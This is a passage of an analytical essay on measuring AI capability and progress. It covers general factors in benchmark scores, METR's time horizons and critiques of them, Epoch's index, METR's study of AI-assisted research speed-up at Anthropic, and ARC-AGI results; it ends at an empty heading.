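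Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile. This is sensible because the profile shows which abilities are weak, and nobody has to decide how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The definition of general AI matters at least as much as the method of averaging. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considered the claim that current systems are general AI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. In his analysis, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of abilities or on efficient learning. He did all the scoring himself, so the analysis is best read as a worked example of the problem.

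### A general factor in model scores

A profile shows how many skills a model has, but not whether they are connected. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the early twentieth century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. They often summarise it with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Researchers look for a general factor in language models in much the same way:

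1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that easy and hard benchmarks have the same average and spread.
3. Calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates, from −1 (perfectly opposed) to 1 (perfectly matched).
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.

The weighted sum is the first principal component, and researchers use each model's value on it to estimate that model's general ability. Factor analysis, a related method, also allows for measurement error in each benchmark.

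If the first component explains a large share of the variation, one number says a lot about each model. But the share also depends on how many benchmarks there are. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another to the same degree r, and r isn't negative, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The share of variation that the first component explains depends on the number of benchmarks as well as how strongly they correlate. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variation with ten benchmarks and 75% with two. Explaining half of the variation would be impressive for 20 benchmarks, but with two, the first component explains that much even if they are unrelated.

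The research organisation Epoch AI uses a single dimension in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It gives each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units better should score 88%, and one two units worse should score 12%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. We can then compare two models that share no benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. The index can also cover several years of progress, even as new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy.

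The formula implies that a model with a higher capability number should do better on every benchmark. If two models each beat the other on a different benchmark, at least one of those results counts as a deviation from the formula. The index is therefore a poor guide to uneven abilities, though it summarizes overall progress well. It can't rank AlphaFold, because AlphaFold can't be run on the benchmarks.

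### Explanations for the factor

Benchmark scores can be correlated without a shared ability, for example because larger models do better on all the benchmarks. Suppose ten benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a general factor will appear to explain 68% of the variation. But among models of the same size, a good score on one benchmark wouldn't help predict scores on the others.

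In practice, skill in one area does seem to come with skill in others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of benchmark scores. He found that the dominant factor in an ordinary factor analysis appeared to be a stand-in for model size. He then built a model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the data better. Its estimates of capabilities also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method based on scaling laws. Size therefore doesn't explain all the patterns in the scores, but the remaining patterns don't look much like a single general ability.

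This counts against the claim that a model has something like an IQ. But the scaling view would predict a factor that tracks size, whereas making AlphaFold larger would not have made it any better at law.

Benchmark scores may also correlate because the benchmarks overlap. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the debate about general intelligence back to the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman believed in a general ability, while Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without one. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a general factor explaining about 55% of the variation, even though no general ability exists.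 Language model benchmarks overlap because most of them require a model to read English, follow instructions and give an answer in the right format.

Scores in different subjects can also rise together because of developers' choices. A company that wants its next model to do well everywhere will gather more data on mathematics, law, programming and medicine at the same time, and scores in all four will rise even if training in one subject does nothing for the others. This explanation is less plausible for people, because they don't usually study for every part of an intelligence test at once.

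Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and instead measure a model's average performance across many different tasks. As evidence against a single ability, they report that models' scores on ARC-AGI do not predict their ranking well on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That is not very surprising, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. Their proposal also depends on which tasks are included in the average.

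They also suggest looking at how success changes as tasks get harder, which is more useful. Two models may have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on a mix of easy and hard ones. They count the first as more general, and it is certainly easier to rely on. This test is hard to apply, though, because a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for remembering a grocery list from earlier in the day.

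### A study that found no link

In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between legal skill and general reasoning in six language models and concluded that there wasn't one. They gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, covering seven areas of law, and 240 reasoning problems of four kinds, based on well-known experiments about human error. In one problem, the model has to say whether a man called Jack is more likely to be a professor, or a professor who plays the piano. The second can't be more likely, because every professor who plays the piano is also a professor. The researchers ran each test five times over 30 days and averaged the results.

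| Model | Law | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude 2 | 59.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 | 55.6 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral | 36.5 | 31.8 |

Alsagheer and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each model. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. They inferred that language models are collections of narrow skills, and that improving a model in one field does little for its general reasoning.

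The method can't support this conclusion. Testing whether people who are good at law are also good at logic requires comparing many people, rather than correlating one person's marks in contracts and criminal law with their marks on logic puzzles. It is also unclear how to pair seven areas of law with four kinds of puzzle. The published significance levels imply that each correlation rests on about seven pairs of numbers, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant.

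Across the six models in the table, however, the two columns have a strong positive correlation of about 0.83. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and the plausible range runs from about 0.05 to 0.98. The correlation also can't show why good scores go together, because the stronger models may be newer, larger or better trained. Size alone doesn't explain the results very well. Alsagheer and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at about 175 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 70 billion, but Llama did much better at law.

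The individual scores give some support to their broader point. Llama 3 came close to Claude 2 in law but was 29 points behind it in reasoning. Claude 2 beat GPT-4 in reasoning but scored lower in law. Alsagheer and colleagues also found that models, including GPT-4, often gave different answers when asked the same question again, which would be a concern in legal work even if the average score was high.

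### Evidence of transfer

To test directly whether skills are connected, researchers could take two copies of one model, train one further in a single subject such as mathematics, and then test both in other subjects. If the trained copy also improved in law, and its new training material contained no law, the skill would have transferred. Comparing finished models can't show this, because they differ in too many ways.

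OpenAI reported that GPT-1 did well on a range of language tasks after brief fine-tuning. This suggests that pre-training gave it something useful for many of them, though every task involved understanding written English. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams hardly changed after training on human feedback. So predicting text seems to produce widely useful skills, and training on human feedback doesn't add much to a model's knowledge.

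The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much less controlled, but it shows uneven improvement. GPT-4 ranked far higher on the bar exam, but no higher in English literature or graduate-school writing. A general ability that improved every skill equally would not produce this pattern.

The ten-ability profile is uneven in a similar way. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers began using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the scores for reasoning and mathematics rose by 7 and 6 points. Hearing and speech was the only other ability to gain at least 6 points, and GPT-4 had scored zero on it. No ability got worse, which fits the idea of a common factor. But the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change in those two and a half years, despite the rapid improvement in mathematics. The coarse scoring may hide some progress, since a model that invents facts half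 as often can still score zero for accuracy.

Whether skills transfer may not matter much for forecasting as long as developers keep training models in every important field. Models would then improve at law and medicine alongside programming because companies trained them in each field. Transfer matters most for work that produces little training data, such as running a small company or handling a new kind of emergency.

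## How fast capabilities have risen, and whether the rise will last

Developers can make up for weak transfer by training models separately in each field, but only while they can keep improving their models. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast models have improved. Its reliability depends on how METR produces the estimates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take a full working day or more. Each comes with written instructions and a program that decides whether the result counts as a success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

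1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and the same scoring program.
3. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The model's time horizon is the length at which its curve crosses 50%.

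The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product, which gives one slow person less influence. For engineers who take 20, 30 and 90 minutes, it is 38 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 47. The curve in the third step is a logistic curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

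A model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁵ minutes, or 32 minutes. It succeeds at 65% of 16-minute tasks and 35% of 64-minute tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about six and a half minutes. So a model with a half-hour horizon can't reliably complete half-hour tasks. The calculation doesn't include how long the model takes.

The human completion times are the weakest part of METR's measurement. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. It also leaves out failed attempts, so a task that half the engineers fail can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between engineers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.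 But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too short. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

### From seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
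|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

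The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left to put an upper limit on its ability. METR had anticipated the problem and in January raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that delayed the problem by only a few months.

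On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. Models still do worse than people on the open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

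That rate agrees with a rough calculation from the table, counting a working week as 40 hours.

| Period | Growth in horizon | Number of doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 88-fold | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 11-fold | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| o1 to GPT-6 Astra | 60-fold | 5.9 | 3.5 |

Each row is based on two models, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but they show growth speeding up. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper. In January, METR estimated an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which is a 17-fold increase each year. The 3.6-month figure came later, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

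If horizons double every 3.6 months from Astra's release, they will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in April 2027, but if they double every seven months, they won't reach it until November 2027.

### A straight line on another scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows a similar trend. It scores GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

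The index rises roughly linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but the two trends are consistent. In Epoch's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark question by the same factor, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the odds. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at an 80% success rate. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

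The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that appear in both datasets and both measures favour tasks that a computer can score. The index does help show whether progress sped up again in 2026, which the horizons are too noisy to settle. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, nearly the same as the rate since 2024. So among released models, there is good evidence that progress accelerated in about 2024, but not much evidence that it has accelerated again since.

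So whether progress is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure capability. The same progress can curve upwards on one reasonable scale and form a straight line on another. Arguments over the shape of METR's chart are therefore about growth in task length, not in capability itself.

### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's sigmoid

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most careful case that the curve is already flattening. It fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 models that were among the best of their time, the last of them from 19 November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. METR's paper had also tried sigmoids, but its fit put the inflection point far in the future.

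The two fits differ largely because they weigh errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, in minutes. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 15², or 225, to their total, while giving GPT-2 ten times its real horizon of 0.04 minutes adds only 0.13. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and six years of growth barely affect it.

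The sigmoid from Ge and colleagues can be reconstructed from its inflection point in early June 2025, where it reaches half its ceiling. On the tasks METR used then, the best horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, so it was roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling near 200. A sigmoid with that ceiling and midpoint that also passes through o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 25 seconds, whereas METR had measured 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second. The curve fits the period since 2019 very poorly, even though its squared error is very low. Ge and colleagues report a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable because they were fitted to minimise different things.

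Weighting recent models heavily has some merit, because a slowdown would appear in them first. But it makes the curve depend on a few noisy measurements from a single year, and the next measurements didn't fit. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. On the same tasks, METR put its horizon at 289 minutes, well above the curve's ceiling of around 200. The uncertainty on that figure was wide enough that the curve could still have been right, but later models were further above the ceiling. METR's newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons, so the equivalent ceiling might be about five hours. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that ceiling, and Astra's horizon of a working week is about eight times it.

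None of this rules out a sigmoid with a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

### Multiplied sigmoids

Their second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It treats a language model's capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning:

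h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The function b describes the quality of base models, and r describes the quality of reasoning training, for models that have had it. Ge and colleagues model b and r as sigmoids. They suggest that base models improved quickly through scale and then levelled off, and that reasoning training arrived just in time to keep the total rising.

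Multiplying the sigmoid growth curves of several technologies can produce what looks like a long exponential. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the technologies' growth rates add up. Suppose three similar technologies have inflection points evenly spaced in time. At first all three grow exponentially, and their product grows as e³ˣ, where x is time. After the first levels off, the product grows roughly as e²ˣ, then as eˣ, and then hardly at all. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of technologies. Researchers must keep finding new technologies to sustain the growth.

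In this simplified version, though, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time shortened from over seven months to under four. The fitted version can speed up because it adds reasoning as a new technology in late 2024. Another technology could arrive later, but the model doesn't estimate how often that happens. The forecast therefore depends on how often big ideas arrive, as does Alexander's argument about new paradigms.

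The fit itself is weak evidence for sigmoids over exponentials. When Ge and colleagues used exponential functions for b and r, the formula's squared error was 14 times as large as with sigmoids. But METR's plain exponential is a special case of that exponential version, with γ₂ set to zero, and it had less than an eighth of the squared error. The more flexible version did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

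They put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, dates that can be checked against later events. OpenAI's text-prediction figures barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but Zvi points out that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and that there was a huge leap by GPT-6.2, with a still better model inside the company. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how it measured the models, and OpenAI admits that it tested them on only a small amount of text. If the figures are roughly right, progress in base models had paused but not reached a ceiling.

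The inflection date for reasoning, June 2026, gives a clearer test. A sigmoid can only double once more after its inflection point. If Ge and colleagues are right, base models also had little room left to improve by then, so horizons should no more than roughly double from their June level. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more that spring, and Astra's horizon of a week in September is perhaps two and a half times as long. Both numbers are too uncertain to refute the forecast, but another two doublings would refute it.

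### When a tenfold increase is easy

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and instead used data from 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with length. They also gave each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take a person ten minutes may not be equally hard for a machine.

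Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the task's length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model that can do three-minute tasks needs to become only a little better to do half-hour ones. Going from half an hour to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. When they fitted their approach to part of the data and used it to predict the rest, it predicted success better than METR's formula did.

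This result mainly affects how we should read 2023 and 2024. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 at the start of that period to about 40 for o1 at the end, so most of the elevenfold increase fell in the flat region. Progress in those two years was probably less impressive than the chart suggests. Since then the best models have been beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling again reflects a substantial gain, so the correction makes the recent acceleration look larger. The flat region may also help explain why early estimates of the doubling time varied so much, because a small difference in ability there produces a large difference in horizon.

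Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They point out that METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the points didn't have to fall on a line. The pattern over time is therefore a real finding about these tasks. They question whether multiplying the horizon by a given amount means the same thing everywhere on the chart. Nobody yet knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks.

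### Was 2018 a break?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, says that scores on language benchmarks improved smoothly both before and after transformers arrived. He therefore disputes that something new started with the GPT series in 2018.

We can't test this with METR's chart because it starts with GPT-2. Extending the early trend back to the image-recognition network of 2012 gives a horizon of about two milliseconds, which doesn't correspond to any task. Benchmarks for single skills such as translation go back much further, and GPT-1 fits Christiano's description reasonably well. It beat the previous best results on most of its tests, but earlier record-holders had also improved on the results before theirs.

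However, a score on one task can't show how many tasks the same model can do. In 2017 the best translation system and the best question-answering system were separate programs, but by 2020 GPT-3 could attempt both tasks from a written description. Scores on either task might still have risen smoothly across those years. So models may have started to become much broader in 2018 without any change in how fast they improved at a particular skill.

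If Christiano is right, a new idea as important as the transformer could arrive without a visible jump in capabilities. Sceptics who say general AI needs such an idea and optimists who say the trend will continue could then both be right, because the trend may already be the result of such ideas, none of which caused a visible jump. His view is also a reason to choose an early starting date when applying Lindy's law.

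Smooth progress can still be fast, and Christiano himself expects it to be. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon.

### Compute, money, data and ideas

Whether growth lasts depends on its causes, which include more spending, cheaper chips and better methods. One way to combine them is to measure effective compute, which is the amount of computation developers use multiplied by how much they get out of each unit. The yearly growth factors from spending, chips and methods multiply to give the growth in effective compute.

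Suppose that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and that each year chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and methods become three times as efficient. The last two numbers are made up for illustration. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year, or 4.2-fold if spending stops growing. Assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 5.9 if spending stopped growing. That would slow the trend considerably but not stop it. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

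Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe AI gains in 2025 that came largely without larger training runs, which suggests that ideas mattered more than size. Between the start of the year and October, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in over 100 fields, it rose from about 5% to 25%. They conclude that there are more clever techniques to discover and that continued improvement is more likely than a plateau. Ge and colleagues interpret the same burst of progress as the steep phase of one new technology.

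Part of the burst may have been temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training computation. When that share was perhaps 1%, a company could increase it many times over without a much larger budget, but once it reaches half, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Sutskever said in November 2025 that, from what he had heard, companies already used more computation for reinforcement learning than for initial training. If so, this one-off gain was nearly used up by the end of that year. Horizons still kept doubling through 2026, perhaps because base models had begun to improve again.

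Data may be a tighter limit than money. By LeCun's figures, the amount of training text grew only two- to threefold between 2023 and 2026, much more slowly than spending on hardware. Developers have partly made up for this with problems whose answers a program can check, which are almost unlimited in mathematics and coding. A shortage of data in other fields would therefore appear first as a widening gap between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index would largely fail to measure this gap.

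### METR's study of Anthropic

AI itself is the newest possible cause. If models speed up the research that produces better models, growth could continue or accelerate even if other inputs grow no faster. METR tried to measure this effect in a study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Its staff also saw scores for three unreleased models that were better than anything the public could use.

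The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is the basis for the claim of two years' progress in one.

The interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its analysis choices, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders, which is easier than staying in front.

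METR itself raised further doubts, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

The unreleased models are important to the result. Zvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos arrived, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, but it didn't include the newest internal models.

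### How much of it is AI?

METR also discounts causes other than training compute. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's speed-up, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

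Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model reckoned on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had said a few months earlier about Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual tasks do. When AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

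1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster (s = 12), the overall pace doubles. A twelvefold gain on some tasks is therefore compatible with a doubled pace overall. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would rise only to 2.2 times the original, because people would still have to do the other 45%. The next doubling requires AI to take over some of that remaining work.

OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, that answer implies that a team with agents produces about 1.7 times as much as the same team without them, which is similar to METR's estimate. A researcher who believed in a twelvefold gain should have offered over 90%. The question was hypothetical and asked at a different company, and reluctance to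 lose colleagues may have lowered the answers, but they support METR's estimate better than they support the Slack polls.

AI's help with research is becoming expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in one month, and the top tenth by usage used at least $23,000. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but chips that are running agents can't be used for training. AI can replace some of the other inputs to research, but it is still subject to their limits.

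### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its conclusions and say when they depended on missing material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so readers who could see everything might still disagree about the 80%.

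ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important number in the study.

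METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the speed of research. Anthropic had reached a different answer about the threshold, though the two groups had access to much of the same data.

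The acceleration will feed on itself only if AI speeds up research by more than the work needed to build each new generation of models grows. The study could only partly address this. Suppose each generation makes research 50% faster. If the next one takes 20% more work to build, it arrives in 80% of the time. A first cycle of twelve months is then followed by cycles of 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and in theory an unlimited number of them would fit into five years. If each generation instead takes 80% more work than the last, every cycle is 20% longer than the one before, and AI's help only reduces the slowdown. METR saw no strong diminishing returns of that kind, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the analysis of them from the public version.

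## Performance on unfamiliar problems

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index mostly cover kinds of work that developers can train for, so a steep rise on them doesn't answer Marcus's main objection, that language models do well only on problems resembling their training data. Outsiders can't easily test this because companies don't publish what they train on. Researchers have tried giving models altered versions of familiar problems, new kinds of puzzles, and unsolved mathematical problems.

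### Altered problems and longer puzzles

Two studies by researchers at Apple were for a time the best-known evidence that models fail on unfamiliar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Scores fell by up to 65% when the team added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picked over three days, for example, some models subtracted five kiwis that were described as smaller than average.

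Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance could explain many of the smaller drops, and that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder for people too. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored almost as well when only the names and numbers changed. The errors caused by irrelevant clauses are harder to dismiss, although some schoolchildren would probably also make the mistake of subtracting the five kiwis.

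*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on short stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks, and giving them the method barely helped. One model also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, although it could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. The team suggested that the web contains few examples of such river puzzles, and the sceptics' account would predict failure in that case.

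Alex Lawsen pointed out in a rebuttal that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, and that the tallest towers needed more text than the models could write. Neither point explains the failure on 11 moves or the collapse at ten disks. But LeCun's formula for compounding errors can explain the collapse, because a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden limit on reasoning. If a model gets 0.5% of moves wrong and never recovers, it solves the puzzle with five disks 86% of the time, with eight disks 28% of the time and with ten disks 0.6% of the time.

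Both studies tested models that are long out of date. An agent that can run code can solve any Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a short program, and GPT-6 Astra has since written long mathematical proofs that a single wrong step would have ruined. So the collapse doesn't look permanent. The river puzzle raises the more lasting question of whether models still depend on having seen similar problems.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

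Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests to answer that question. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how they have changed. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the grids contain green lines on a black background, and the rule is to use yellow to fill every area the lines enclose. People take about 30 seconds per task.

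The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. One method behind the rise was test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it. Scores then jumped again with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Language models that don't reason step by step were still doing badly in March 2026, so the sceptics were right that scaling up the 2023 approach wouldn't be enough for this test.

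ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each task. In one, a key at the top of the grid shows which colour to use for shapes with one, two or three holes, and the solver colours the shapes below to match. People take about five minutes per task. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch in March that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while language models without reasoning scored zero. The best reasoning model scored about 3% that May. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

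Part of that rise may have come from training on ARC material. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but not that it included the private tasks.

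A model can also benefit from practice without having seen the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, train it on the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat the process. With millions of such puzzles, most new tasks would resemble something the model had practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, perhaps unintentionally.

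### Games without instructions

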